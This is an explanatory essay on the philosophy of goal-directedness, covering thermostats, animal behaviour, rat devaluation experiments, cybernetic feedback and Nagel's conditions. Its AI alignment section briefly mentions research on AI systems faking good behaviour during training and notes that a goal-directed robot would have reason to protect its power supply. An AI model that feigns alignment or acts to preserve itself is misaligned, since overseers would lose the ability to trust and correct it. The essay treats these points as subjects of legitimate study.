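# Does goal-directedness belong to an agent's goals or to the means of satisfying them?

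## What a goal is, and what the means to it are

Goal-directedness is the property of being aimed at an outcome. A person planning a journey has it, and so, on most accounts, does a woodpecker hunting for grubs. Whether a thermostat has it is less settled. The study of ends and goals is called teleology, from the Greek *telos*, an end, and dates back at least to Plato and Aristotle. Much of the modern argument concerns the difference between a goal and the physical means of reaching it. Some writers hold that a system is goal-directed because of the goal it has, while others look to the means, either the system's behavior or the body that produces it.

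The psychologist William James (1918), in *The Principles of Psychology*, first published in 1890, illustrated the contrast with iron filings and Romeo. Filings fly to a nearby magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card forever and never go round its edge. Romeo also moves straight towards Juliet when nothing is in the way, but if a wall separates them, he climbs it or finds another way round. The filings' path is fixed, and whether it ends at the magnet depends on accidents, while Romeo can take any number of paths to the same end.

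A frog differs from an air bubble in the same way. If both start at the bottom of a vessel of water, with an upside-down jar full of water above them, the bubble rises and gets stuck under the glass, while the frog searches, swims back down and comes out around the rim. James described the frog's behavior as "the fixed end, the varying means", and he made the pursuit of ends by chosen means his test for the presence of mind.

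The test gives an awkward result for headless frogs. Physiologists of the time put acid on a headless frog's right knee, and the frog wiped it off with its right foot. When they amputated that foot, the frog would often use the left one instead. Two of them, Pflüger and Lewes, took this as evidence of purpose. They argued that a mere mechanism could produce only one fixed movement, so the frog would have kept waving its right stump, which James admits sometimes happens. James quotes the argument without endorsing it. A chapter later, he describes frogs switching feet in the same way when the spinal cord is all that remains of their central nervous system, and he compares the regularity of their wiping to that of a jumping-jack.

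James combined two ideas here. He says that when conditions change, an intelligent agent changes its activity but keeps the same end, because an idea of the end helps determine what the agent does before it reaches that end. The first idea is about behaviour, which an onlooker could check, while the second is about something inside the agent. A headless frog may satisfy one without the other, and two of the later accounts of goal-directedness differ on which to keep.

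### Goal, means, behaviour, embodiment

*Goal* here means the outcome, or set of outcomes, that counts as success for a system. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), an early paper in cybernetics (the study of control in machines and animals), defines a goal more narrowly, as a final condition in which the behaving object reaches a definite relation, in time or space, to some other object or event. That definition suits a torpedo, which has finished when it hits its target, but it suits a thermostat badly, because a thermostat's job is never done. The philosopher Mark Bedau gives a similar example in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, the kidneys and muscles that together hold the concentration of water in a mammal's blood near 90 per cent. Success for such systems means staying within a range, so the definition used here allows a set of outcomes.

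The means to a goal are a system's behaviour and the body and mechanism that produce it. Rosenblueth and colleagues define behaviour very broadly, as any change of a thing with respect to its surroundings. They give the example of a person who lifts a glass of water to drink. They argue that the person selects the purpose but not the muscle contractions, which follow automatically. So the goal is to have the glass at the mouth, and the means are the arm and its movements.

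*Embodiment* means that a system exists in a particular physical structure, which determines what it can sense and do. To chase and intercept a moving light, a machine needs a photoelectric cell and an internal organisation that can interpret the cell's signal. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggest that a bloodhound follows its quarry's trail and never cuts ahead because its nose registers only distance, through the strength of the scent.

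### A thermostat, part by part

A household thermostat has all of this on a small scale. Suppose its dial is set to 20 °C, the set point. Behind the dial is a sensor. In the simplest models, the sensor is a strip of two metals that expand by different amounts as they warm, which makes the strip bend. The bending strip trips a switch, and *The Road to Wanting*, a 2025 online essay, points out that nothing in the device needs to represent the temperature as a number. A wire runs from the switch to a heater, which warms the room. *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, by the computer scientist John McCarthy (1979), gives a simple rule for such a device, in which the heat turns on when the room is a degree below the setting, turns off when it is a degree above, and otherwise stays as it is.

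The goal is a room at between 19 and 21 °C. The dial is a piece of plastic whose position determines which temperatures count as success. It is one of the means, along with the strip, the switch, the wire and the heater. The goal and the means can be hard to separate in practice, because if the dial works by shifting the point at which the strip trips the switch, turning it both sets the goal and alters the mechanism.

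No single part of the thermostat seems to make it goal-directed. A thermostat still in its box has a set point, so even this obvious candidate doesn't seem to be enough. The sensor alone is a thermometer, and the heater alone would keep heating at 30 °C. The room can be at exactly the right temperature on a day in May with no device in the house. These parts look aimed at something only when they are assembled, but that doesn't establish that the arrangement as a whole is what makes the thermostat goal-directed. The arrangement may matter only because it is how the set point has its effect, or the set point may be just one more feature of the arrangement, with no special standing.

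McCarthy ascribes to a thermostat one of three beliefs at any moment (the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and the goal that the room should be OK. He admits that he does this partly to provoke. Nobody needs such language to understand a thermostat. Its benefit, on his account, is that the ascribed beliefs stay much the same across thermostats that measure temperature by different mechanisms.

That is one end with many means, as in Romeo's case, except that the means vary from device to device and hardly vary within a single thermostat. The heater may run for longer or shorter, but if it breaks down, the thermostat has no other way to warm the room. By James's standard, the thermostat falls between Romeo and the iron filings, probably nearer the filings.

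### Functions, and outcomes that merely happen

Goals and functions both relate a means to an end, but a thing can have a function without having a goal. In *Teleology*, the philosopher Matthew Tugby gives the example of the metal strip, which has the function of gauging temperature, though it would be odd to call that its goal. On the theory Tugby defends, a thing has a function when it contributes towards a goal of some system, so the strip has its function because it serves the goal of the whole system. A thing can also have a function it never fulfils, as a knife has the function of cutting even if it never cuts anything.

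In biology, a goal can also differ from a function. As the philosopher of biology Samir Okasha (2022) remarks in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is. Behaviour can have both a goal and a function, and these often coincide. For example, attracting mates is both the goal and the function of a bird's courtship dance. As a case where they differ, Okasha discusses the philosopher Larry Wright's example of freshwater plankton that move up and down in the water over the course of a day. Wright held that the goal of this movement is to keep the light around the plankton constant, which experiments with artificial lamps can establish, and thought its function was to keep their oxygen supply steady. Okasha thinks the likelier benefit is avoiding predators, but he accepts the point that what a behaviour tracks may only be correlated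 with what makes the behaviour worth having.

A thing also does not acquire a goal by being useful to someone who has one. People design clocks for a purpose, but Rosenblueth and colleagues observe that a clock's movement does not tend towards any specific final condition. Likewise, a gun can be fired at random as readily as at a target.

Other outcomes merely happen. A marble dropped anywhere inside a bowl ends up at the bottom, and returns there after a knock. A pendulum in air comes to rest at the lowest point of its arc. Bedau treats both as clear cases of systems without goals, and most people would agree, although it is difficult to say exactly what they lack. The thermostat also produces such outcomes. Its heater dries the air and runs up a bill every winter as dependably as it warms the room, but nobody counts the bill as success. Regularity alone therefore doesn't identify which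 outcome is the goal.

### Content, pursuit and success

Three questions about goals are easy to confuse: which goal a system has (*content*), whether it is pursuing any goal (*pursuit*), and whether it succeeds (*success*). A householder can change the answer to any one of these questions about the thermostat without changing the other two.

Turning the thermostat's dial from 20 down to 17 °C changes the content of its goal. The switch still opens and closes by the same rule, and once the room has cooled, its temperature again matches the setting, so pursuit and success are unchanged.

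Suppose someone turns the dial back to 20 and then cuts the wire to the heater on a mild day, when the sun keeps the room at 20 anyway. The dial and the room are both still at 20, but the system has stopped pursuing that temperature, so the room will fall below 20 on the first cold night.

One might object that the thermostat itself has not changed, since its strip still bends and its switch still closes. McCarthy considers this case and would still say that the thermostat knows whether the room is too cold, because saying so could help whoever comes to repair it. The disagreement is partly about which system is meant, since the thermostat works as before but the heating system it belongs to no longer regulates anything. A claim that something pursues a goal therefore needs to specify which system pursues it.

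If the wire is mended but a window is left open in January, the heater runs without a break and the room stays at 14 °C. The goal's content and its pursuit are intact, but the pursuit fails. McCarthy had a similar mishap at home, when the upstairs rooms grew too hot. He asked whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed the rooms were cold, or the furnace thermostat wrongly believed the water was. Neither was at fault. A controller had tried to shut off the hot water, but a valve had stuck. The household coped by switching everything off until the whole house cooled, then letting both floors warm up together. The system's control rule never called for this, but McCarthy notes that the system was physically capable of it, even if it lacked "the knowledge or the will".

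Living things fail in this way too. A salmon may head for the stream where it hatched even though that stream has dried up. Okasha uses this case against attempts to define goal-directedness by feedback alone. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a machine that steers towards a moving light but overcorrects, swings wider each time and misses. Both the salmon and the machine seem to have had a goal and pursued it.

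We make errors when we infer the answer to one question from the answer to another. Suppose a faulty strip makes the thermostat reliably hold the room at 26 °C with the dial at 20. If a system's goal is whatever state it keeps returning to, then the thermostat's goal is 26 °C and it is working perfectly. Bedau objects that purely behavioural definitions in general treat a defective system as directed at the wrong goal, when we would naturally say that it is missing the right one. The opposite error is to infer pursuit from success, which would attribute a goal to the marble and to the disconnected thermostat in its sunny room.

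### Four answers

Whether goal-directedness belongs to goals or to means is mainly a question about what it takes for a system to pursue an outcome, whatever the outcome is and whether or not it comes about.

On one view, a system is goal-directed because something in it specifies an outcome and helps cause its behaviour. On a second view, it is goal-directed because it adjusts its behaviour so that it reaches the same end from different starting points and despite disturbances. Michael Timothy Bennett, who works on the theory of artificial intelligence, locates goal-directedness in the system's body, which restricts what the system can do. On a fourth view, a system is goal-directed when an observer can usefully describe and predict it as though it had a goal.

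## The view that goal-directedness depends on having a goal

Two cases suggest that people are goal-directed because of the goals they have, and that the body only determines how much they can do to achieve them. In the first, an accident leaves a pianist paralysed from the neck down. She can no longer play, but she may want to as much as ever, and if a surgeon offered to restore the use of her hands, she would accept for that reason. In the second, equally strong identical twins pull on opposite ends of a rope, each trying to drag the other over a line. Their bodies and movements are nearly the same, but they want incompatible outcomes.

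Neither example separates a goal from the body altogether. The pianist still has a working brain, and if the twins want different things, their brains presumably differ somewhere. A defender of the view can accept this and still hold that whatever specifies the outcome and guides behaviour towards it matters more than the rest of the physical system.

This view also explains how an end can affect what comes before it. A traveller's idea of arriving can cause her to set out, even though her arrival is still in the future and can't yet cause anything. Similarly, a salmon can head for a stream that has dried up because a state inside the fish can still specify that stream.

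Okasha also points out that people can be erratic in pursuing goals. Someone may pursue a goal for a few minutes and then do something else, or give up at the first setback. Such behaviour is much less steady than a body's regulation of its temperature, but most theorists still count deliberate human action as goal-directed. Okasha thinks it counts because it comes from a conscious representation of the goal.

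### Three contexts in which biologists attribute goals

When biologists attribute goals, they can't always mean conscious representations, because they attribute goals to things without minds. Okasha distinguishes three contexts in which they do so.

One mid-twentieth-century debate was about what makes living processes in general look purposive. The biologist Ernst Mayr held that the goal of a bacterium's movement is to reach an area with more oxygen, and that the goal of meiosis is to make sperm and egg cells, which have half the usual number of chromosomes. A dividing cell can't picture the result, but Mayr thought that an evolved program, written mainly in DNA, encodes the endpoint before the process begins.

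In research on animal minds, *goal-directed* has a narrower meaning. It applies only to behaviour that comes from something like a belief and something like a desire, so by definition it requires a mental representation of the goal. An insect flying towards a light is goal-directed by Mayr's standard, but in this research it is an example of mere instinct. The piping plover is a better candidate. When a predator approaches, the bird feigns a broken wing and leads the intruder away from its young, adjusting the display to the predator's position and movements. The ethologist Carolyn Ristau argued that the best explanation is that the plover wants to lead the intruder away.

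Evolutionary biologists also talk as if organisms had goals when they explain why a trait evolved. They may say that worker honeybees eat eggs laid by other workers because they want the queen's offspring to be reared instead. Okasha points out that a bee's nervous system is too simple, and its behaviour too rigid, for this to be literally true. The bee's "goal" is the evolutionary function of its behaviour. He defends this way of talking as useful provided an animal's traits all serve one overall purpose, which they sometimes don't. For example, an ant infected with a certain liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it. This helps the parasite complete its life cycle, so a biologist who treated the ant as a single agent pursuing its own survival would misunderstand its behaviour.

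Only the study of animal minds requires a mental representation. The view that goal-directedness depends on having a goal can apply more widely if the inner state that specifies the outcome need not be mental. Okasha considers this possibility for the processes that interested Mayr. He rejects Mayr's genetic program as at best a metaphor, because genes respond to their surroundings and don't work like a fixed list of instructions. But he thinks that an organism or one of its parts could represent a goal unconsciously, compare that representation with its actual state, and change its state to match. Some animal behaviour works this way, but it is less clear whether a tadpole's development into a frog does. The tadpole's genes would have to represent the adult frog, and it is controversial whether genes represent such things.

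The philosopher Ernest Nagel objected to Mayr that nobody observes the supposed program when judging that a process is goal-directed, so the judgement must rest on behaviour. Okasha replies that this confuses how we recognise something with what makes it what it is. People recognised gold by its colour and weight long before anyone knew about atomic numbers, and they could be fooled by other yellow metals.

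Behaviour can mislead in the same way. *Portia* spiders hunt by making long detours around obstacles, during which they lose sight of their prey. They seem to scan the terrain and plan a route before they set off. Experiments indicate that they instead follow a rule of thumb, choosing each direction by whether they see horizontal lines. Okasha concludes that explaining the detour by beliefs and desires would be anthropomorphic and would hinder understanding of it. On a view that requires a represented goal, the detour is therefore not goal-directed, unless something else in the spider specifies the prey as the end of the hunt.

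### A test with rats and devalued food

If behaviour can mislead, the view needs some way to tell whether a represented goal is causing it. Psychologists have a way to do this for rats. A rat that presses a lever for food may do so because it wants the food, or because past rewards have made it a habit to press whenever the lever is there. The two kinds of pressing look the same, but in the second case the food explains how the habit formed and plays no part in what the rat does now.

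To tell them apart, Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, changed how much the rats liked the food. In two experiments, hungry rats learned to press a lever for one type of food and received another type regardless of what they did. Away from the lever, the researchers then gave an experimental group an aversion to the food it had worked for, and a control group an aversion to the free food. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes this method, which psychologists call outcome devaluation. After the rats ate sucrose pellets, the researchers injected the rats with lithium chloride, which made them ill. After several pairings, the rats ate fewer pellets.

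Finally, the rats had access to the lever again, but pressing it produced nothing. In both experiments, rats with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed less than rats with an aversion to the free food. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

The result is informative because the final test included no food. If pellets had kept arriving, the rats could have learned to stop pressing simply because each press produced something nasty. Without pellets, they had to combine two things they had learned separately, that pressing produces this food and that this food is now unpleasant. A habit linking the lever to pressing contains no information about the food, so a change in the food's value would not alter it. The control rats had also been ill, which rules out the simpler explanation that illness or a food aversion makes rats less active in general.

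The psychologist Anthony Dickinson made this one of two criteria for goal-directed action. According to Okasha, the criteria require the action to be sensitive both to whether its outcome is currently a goal for the animal and to whether the action causes the outcome. To meet the second criterion, a rat must be able to learn that a reward it used to get by one action now depends on another. Okasha finds this too demanding, because an animal could act on something like a belief and a desire without being able to reason about causes. The devaluation result bears only on the first criterion. It is evidence that something in the rat represents the food and affects its pressing, but not that the rat thinks through a plan.

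Adams reported in 1982 that extensive training could remove the effect, so that rats kept pressing the lever for food they no longer wanted. The usual interpretation is that their pressing had become a habit. This supports the view that goal-directedness depends on something inside the animal, because the same movement on the same lever can depend on the food's value early in training but not later. It also means that an animal can be goal-directed in some of the things it does and not in others, and that this can change with practice.

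Later experiments complicated the result. Balleine and colleagues trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in sequence for sugar water, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. Half of the rats received an injection of lithium chloride immediately after the session with sugar water, and the others received it six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar. Both groups had performed the first action a little under six times a minute and the second between six and seven times. In a test without sugar the next day, the rats that had been injected immediately after the session performed the first action as often as the others, but the second action less often.

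In a further experiment, all the rats were injected immediately, and half tasted the sugar again before the test. These rats performed the first action less than rats given only water, but the second action was unaffected. Balleine and colleagues conclude that two processes are involved. The second action, which is closer to the food, loses its appeal through a simpler, Pavlovian kind of learning as soon as the food has been paired with illness. The first action depends on the value the rat has experienced, so it changes only when the rat tastes the food again and finds it unpleasant.

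A fall in pressing is therefore weaker evidence of a represented goal than it seems, since it may come from the Pavlovian process. The fall in the earlier action after a second taste is stronger evidence. But it also shows that a rat can keep working for food it would reject on contact, because whatever represents the food's value is out of date. Similarly, a person might order a dish he used to love and discover at the first mouthful that he no longer likes it. Until then he had a goal, although it was a poor guide to what he would enjoy.

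### Goals and engines in AI alignment

Writers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend, have applied a version of this view to machines. The 2021 post *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*, based on research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, roughly defines an agent as *mechanistically* goal-directed if it can be divided into a goal and an optimisation process that pursues it. An optimisation process here is a procedure that finds ways of doing better by some standard, as a chess program does when it searches through possible moves.

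The post contrasts this with *behavioural* goal-directedness, which an agent has if describing it in terms of goals helps predict what it does. People can be honest in two similar ways. Someone is behaviourally honest if she tends to tell the truth, and mechanistically honest if she values telling the truth. A swindler who never has an opportunity to profit from a lie might be only behaviourally honest.

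On the mechanistic definition, the part of the agent that contains the goal should be fairly compact, and the process that pursues the goal should work in a broad range of environments. The definition doesn't require the agent to look far ahead. The post treats far-sighted agents as more dangerous than short-sighted ones but no more goal-directed, because their mechanisms could differ only in a single number that sets how much future results count.

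A system could have one kind of goal-directedness without the other. A program might solve mazes by searching through the possible paths, or by applying a good collection of rules of thumb. The post conjectures that with sufficiently complicated goals and diverse environments, anything that behaves in a goal-directed way will also have the corresponding mechanism, because rules of thumb will eventually be insufficient. It offers no proof and leaves open how much a large collection of such rules could achieve.

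Adam Shimi, who had recently written a review of the subject with two colleagues, objected to the maze example. He argued that the two solvers would behave alike only in the mazes someone had tried. If two systems did behave alike in all situations, he thought the internal difference would be irrelevant. This challenges the view directly, but its force depends on what we want the concept for. If the aim is to predict behaviour, a difference that could never affect behaviour is useless. In practice, though, people test a machine in only some situations, and the mechanism may be the best evidence of what it will do in the others. This is one reason researchers have begun to search for representations of goals inside language models.

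Real systems may not divide neatly into goals and the means of pursuing them. Carlsmith, in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, contrasts "clean" and "messy" goal-directedness. A cleanly goal-directed system has what he calls a goal slot and a goal-pursuing engine, which includes a model of the world and the ability to reason about means and ends. If training changes the contents of the slot, the same engine pursues the new goal. A messy system appears to have a goal because of a mix of heuristics, impulses and desires, each triggered by particular circumstances, and it is hard to say which parts are goals and which are beliefs or abilities.

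Carlsmith doesn't find the distinction fully clear. He relates it to the distinction between robust pursuit of a goal and "sphex-ish" behaviour, named after a digger wasp. Sphex-ish behaviour stops promoting its apparent goal when circumstances change a little. This is a matter of degree, and he suspects that humans are somewhere in the middle. People can reason their way to a decent first attempt at a new task, but they also grab a cookie while passing the jar without deciding to. A bond trader with well-trained instincts may beat one who reasons through every trade, though the same instincts might fail in another market.

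To show how values and abilities can mix, Carlsmith imagines two equally intelligent and fit applicants for a job on a factory farm. Bob is a soft-hearted animal rights advocate who wants the wages to donate to animal charities. Fred doesn't care about the animals or the money, but loves doing the farm's tasks efficiently. Bob would probably do the job worse than Fred, because he would handle the animals more gently and be distracted by horror. If people's values were cleanly separate from their abilities, Bob could apply his abilities to the job and do it as well as Fred. But his compassion is a value that also affects what he notices and how he moves, so removing it would change other things about him.

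This is awkward for the mechanistic definition. If only cleanly divided systems count, then humans, who are supposed to be the clearest case, only partly qualify. It seems more reasonable to require that a represented outcome guides behaviour, but not that it is a separate part of the system. Bob plainly has the goal of helping animals, however widely it is spread through his mind. But a goal that is spread out is harder to find and to distinguish from the means.

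### Shah's objection and the twitching robot

A more basic objection is that having a goal may be too easy. Economists and AI theorists often describe what an agent wants with a *utility function*, which assigns each outcome a number for how strongly the agent prefers it. A familiar argument is that any sensible agent should act as if it had one. If someone prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny for each improvement, a trader can keep swapping his fruit and collect a penny each time. AI Impacts, in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, summarises the lesson as the claim that, whatever you care about, you do best to give it consistent numerical values and maximise their expected sum.

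The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that having a utility function does not imply having a goal, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. On his argument, even if a very intelligent machine must have a utility function because it would presumably avoid being exploited, it doesn't follow that it has a goal. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a sympathetic but critical reply, discusses his example of a robot that only twitches.

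Suppose the robot has a loose wire, and in each of three seconds it either twitches or stays still, giving eight possible sequences. Say it twitches, stays still, then twitches again. Under a utility function that assigns 1 to that sequence and 0 to the other seven, the robot has achieved the highest possible score. If the wire had made it twitch twice and then stop, we could have assigned the 1 to that sequence instead.

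The same construction works for any behaviour *b*. If *U*(*x*) = 1 when *x* is *b* and 0 otherwise, then *b* maximises *U*. A rock maximises the function that assigns 1 to lying exactly where it lies. If the robot breaks down after one second, it maximises the function that assigns 1 to doing so. Every system has a utility function of this kind, whatever it does, so we learn nothing about a system by being told that it has one.

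The robot with the loose wire is easy to confuse with one that wants to twitch as often as possible, but it has no reason to repair its wire or protect its power supply, and it does nothing about the wire. A robot that wanted to twitch would have a reason to do both. Its utility for a sequence would be the number of twitches in it, so three twitches would score 3 and the sequence above only 2. Shah agrees that such a machine could be dangerous.

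Shah's argument shows that a goal can't be just any utility function that fits an agent's behavior. Goals may still matter to goal-directedness, but defenders of the view have to explain what more a goal must be. *Literature Review on Goal-Directedness*, the 2021 review by Shimi, Michele Campolo and Joe Collman, found that other researchers largely accepted Shah's point, and uses it to test theories of goal-directedness. A theory must either narrow the class of utility functions that count as goals or use something else in their place.

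### Must the goal be simple, explicit or causally active?

Requiring the goal to be simple narrows the class, but simplicity isn't enough on its own. It does count against the function that fits the robot's exact sequence, which looks contrived because it has to list everything the robot does, while "win at chess" is short and covers countless games. But if the loose wire made the robot twitch every second, the robot would maximise the number of twitches, which is a simple goal, without being goal-directed. The marble in the bowl has a similarly simple candidate goal, to be as low as possible.

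The reply to Shah has a better version of this idea, which compares whole explanations. Consider two computer programs that predict the robot. One just prints "twitch" over and over. The other models the entire world, works out the consequences of every possible movement, and selects the one that scores highest on the robot's supposed utility function. The second program is much longer and predicts no better. For a chess program, the goal-based explanation is better, because working out which move would help it win is usually far easier than working through its code by hand. On this proposal, a system is goal-directed if the shortest or most efficient way of predicting it treats it as pursuing a goal.

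This deals with the robot and probably with the marble, but it makes goal-directedness depend on how the comparison is made. The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. According to the reply, switching languages changes the result by at most a fixed amount, but for a system as simple as the robot, that amount could be larger than the difference being measured. Efficiency also depends on who is predicting. Shah responded that many people without technical expertise have no better model of their laptop than that it is pursuing some goal, and asked whether they should worry about their laptops taking over the world. The proposal is also now closer to Daniel Dennett's intentional stance than to a claim about a goal inside the system. On Dennett's view, a system has goals if treating it as having them is a good way to predict it.

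A defender who wants the goal to be in the system could require the system to represent it explicitly. The robot fails this requirement because its utility function exists only on our piece of paper. Even Shah expects that an agent which maximises an explicitly represented utility function would usually be goal-directed, partly because a function has to be fairly simple for anyone to program it.

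However, explicitly representing a goal is neither sufficient nor necessary for goal-directedness. If an engineer stored the sentence "win at chess" on a memory chip in the twitching robot, and nothing ever read the chip, the robot would contain an explicit goal but twitch exactly as before, much as a thermostat still in its box has a set point but regulates nothing. Shah also points out that many people are goal-directed even though their brains have no built-in goal that they use to choose actions. Requiring explicit representation would wrongly exclude people like Bob. Carlsmith's messy systems raise the same difficulty.

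The remaining requirement, that the goal be causally active, seems the most promising of the three. It means that the system behaves as it does partly because of the state that specifies the outcome. This excludes the unread chip, and it excludes Shah's invented functions, since changing the numbers on our paper doesn't affect the twitching. It doesn't require the goal to be simple or to sit in one place. It also explains why devaluation is a good test. When the researchers changed the value of the food, the rats' pressing changed in a direction the researchers could predict beforehand. A function written afterwards would have fitted the rats whether they stopped pressing or carried on.

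Even so, being causally active isn't enough to make a standard a goal. Shah mentions an agent that searches through its possible actions and chooses one whose name begins with A. Its standard is explicit, simple and causally active, but the agent doesn't seem to be aiming at anything. Requiring a goal to concern an outcome would exclude this case, since the first letter of an action's name is not an outcome. *Literature Review on Goal-Directedness* suggests that this requirement isn't enough either, because twitching is a state of the world as well as something the robot does, and Shah doesn't count it as a goal.

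It is also unclear what makes an inner state specify an outcome. Suppose someone fits the robot with a knob that controls how fast it twitches. Turning the knob changes the robot's behaviour predictably, but the knob is only a speed control. We say that the thermostat's dial specifies a temperature because the sensor, switch and heater bring the room to the temperature it is set to, and bring it back when the room cools. If we connected the same dial to the robot's motor, it would no longer specify a temperature. For the thermostat, at least, the dial sets a goal because of how the rest of the device behaves.

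## The view that it lies in how behaviour adjusts to reach an end

If a thermostat's dial sets a goal only because of how the rest of the device behaves, perhaps the behaviour is what makes the thermostat goal-directed, and the dial is just one of the parts that shape that behaviour. A falcon hunting a vole behaves similarly on a larger scale. It can start from anywhere in the field, turns when the vole turns, and flies around a bush in its way. An onlooker can see all of this without knowing what, if anything, the falcon has in mind.

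Philosophers call the two features of this behaviour plasticity and persistence. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, defines a system as *plastic* with respect to an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting positions or by different causal routes. It is *persistent* if it compensates, within some range, for disturbances that would otherwise prevent the outcome. On the simplest version of the view, a system is goal-directed if its behaviour is both plastic and persistent with respect to some outcome.

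Neither definition involves wanting or representing anything, so both can apply to a falcon, a kidney or a missile. In a 1950 paper, Arturo Rosenblueth and Norbert Wiener imagined a car chasing a man to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to our analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sense organs and controls steered it instead of a driver. They also thought a machine's goal could differ from its designer's, since a weapon might pursue innocent people. Most defenders of the view hoped to show that "goal" is a convenient word for a certain pattern of ordinary causes.

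### Control by the margin of error

The view grew partly out of a military project. During the Second World War, Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the device was unsuccessful, but it led Wiener to think about purposeful behaviour in terms of negative feedback.

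Rosenblueth and colleagues (1943) reach this idea by classifying behaviour in stages. They consider only what goes into an object and what comes out, and set aside its internal structure. Behaviour is *active* if the object itself supplies the energy for it, so a thrown stone and a bird soaring on the wind are both passive. Active behaviour is *purposeful* if we can interpret it as directed at a goal, and purposeful behaviour is *teleological* if signals from the goal guide it along the way. Some teleological behaviour also involves prediction, as when a cat runs towards where a mouse will be, whereas an amoeba only follows a moving source.

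The guiding signals work by *feedback*, in which part of a system's output returns to it as input. Positive feedback, which can occur in an amplifier, adds to the original signal. Negative feedback reduces an error. Suppose a homing torpedo is pointing 10 degrees to the right of a ship. This error makes the rudder turn the torpedo left. The rudder turns it more gently when it is only 4 degrees off, and straightens at zero. If the ship then moves, a new error appears and the torpedo turns again, so it never needs a plan of its route.

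Feedback can also explain why some purposeful movements fail. A person with a disease of the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, may have no obvious difficulty at rest, but when he lifts a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely as the glass approaches, and the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed that a machine with poorly damped feedback misses its target in the same way, and suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. Presumably the patient still means to drink but can't adjust his movements properly to do so.

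However, some behaviour seems aimed at something without any correction along the way. A snake's strike at a frog is probably too fast for nerve impulses to travel from the snake's eyes to its brain and on to its muscles before the strike ends. Rosenblueth and colleagues call the strike purposeful but not teleological. They also say that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, because some signal from the goal must direct it at some time. Seeing the frog before striking sets the direction of the strike but doesn't correct an error in it. If the strike is aimed at the frog, as it seems to be, aiming can't consist only of correcting errors.

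### Sommerhoff's directive correlation

Gerd Sommerhoff, in *Analytical Biology* (1950), gave a definition that covers the snake. In his definition, an earlier event affects both an animal's action and the circumstances in which it acts. The action and the circumstances are *directively correlated* if, for a range of ways the earlier event could have gone, they would have varied together so as to produce the same later result. For the snake, the earlier event is the frog's position just before the strike, which affects both where the frog is when the strike lands and where the snake strikes. If the frog had been further to the left, the snake would have struck further to the left and still caught it.

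Shivering is a slower example. Suppose a resting woman produces heat at 100 watts and loses it at the same rate, so her core temperature stays at 37 °C. A cold wind then doubles her heat loss to 200 watts. The wind also chills her skin, and signals from her skin make her shiver, which doubles her heat production. Her temperature would stay at 37 °C if production and loss were both 100, 150 or 200 watts, but not if she produced 100 watts and lost 200. If *c* is the strength of the wind, *P*(*c*) her heat production and *L*(*c*) her heat loss, then production and loss are directively correlated because *P*(*c*) = *L*(*c*) for every *c* within some range.

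Her skin can trigger the shivering before her core temperature falls, so it doesn't depend on correcting an existing error. The wind comes first and causes both the heat loss and the shivering, so the future temperature isn't the cause.

### Nagel's conditions applied to body temperature

In *The Structure of Science* (1961), Ernest Nagel built on Sommerhoff's work, and he returned to it in lectures in 1977. He considered a system in some state *G* and the parts whose condition determines whether it stays there. A change in one of these parts might, by itself, take the system out of *G*. Nagel calls the system *directively organised* if, for a range of such changes, the other parts change so that the system stays in *G* or returns to it. A system that can compensate for a wider range of changes is more directively organised.

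For the woman in the wind, *G* is a core temperature near 37 °C. Warming her whole body by one degree takes about 245 kilojoules, or roughly 3.5 kilojoules per kilogram. If she lost heat at 200 watts and produced only 100, she would lose a net 360 kilojoules an hour. Her temperature would fall by about 1.5 degrees an hour, or five degrees in less than three and a half hours. Beni and Friston (2024), in *Carving teleology at its joints*, recall Wiener's remark that a permanent change of five degrees is scarcely consistent with life. By shivering, she produces the missing 100 watts and stays near 37 °C.

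Her body is therefore persistent with respect to this temperature. It is also plastic, because in a hot room it reaches the same temperature by different means, such as sweating and widening the blood vessels near the skin. Both features have limits. In icy water she may lose heat faster than she can produce it, and her temperature will then fall however hard she shivers. A knee jerk, by contrast, is not persistent. If something blocks the leg, the reflex has no other way to complete the kick, and Nagel didn't count it as goal-directed.

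Nagel's third condition, which he took from Sommerhoff, is that the variables controlling *G* must be able to vary independently of one another. No known law of nature may determine the value of one at a given moment from the value of another. Heat production and heat loss meet this condition, since a patient under general anaesthetic, for example, can lose heat quickly without shivering. If a law of physics kept production and loss equal in everything, we could learn nothing from their balance about how this woman's body is organised.

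### The marble in the bowl

Nagel needed the third condition to exclude cases like the marble in a bowl, which seems to meet the first two. If a marble of mass *m* is a small distance *x* from the centre of a bowl whose sides curve with radius *r*, the force back towards the centre is about *mgx*/*r*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. The distance determines the force, so the two can't vary independently, and the marble fails the condition. Nagel contrasted the marble with a steam engine and its Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that spread as the engine speeds up and reduce the steam supply. If an engineer unhooks the governor, the arms can spread by any amount at any engine speed.

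This contrast may hold the marble to a stricter test than the governor. While the governor is attached, the engine's speed determines the spread of the arms about as firmly as the marble's distance from the centre determines the force on it. If we may take the engine apart before asking whether its variables are independent, we could also take the marble out of the bowl, and then its position would no longer determine any push towards the centre. A defender could reply that the governor is a separate mechanism that responds to the engine, and the marble has no such mechanism. But then the separate mechanism explains the difference, and independence is at most a sign of that mechanism.

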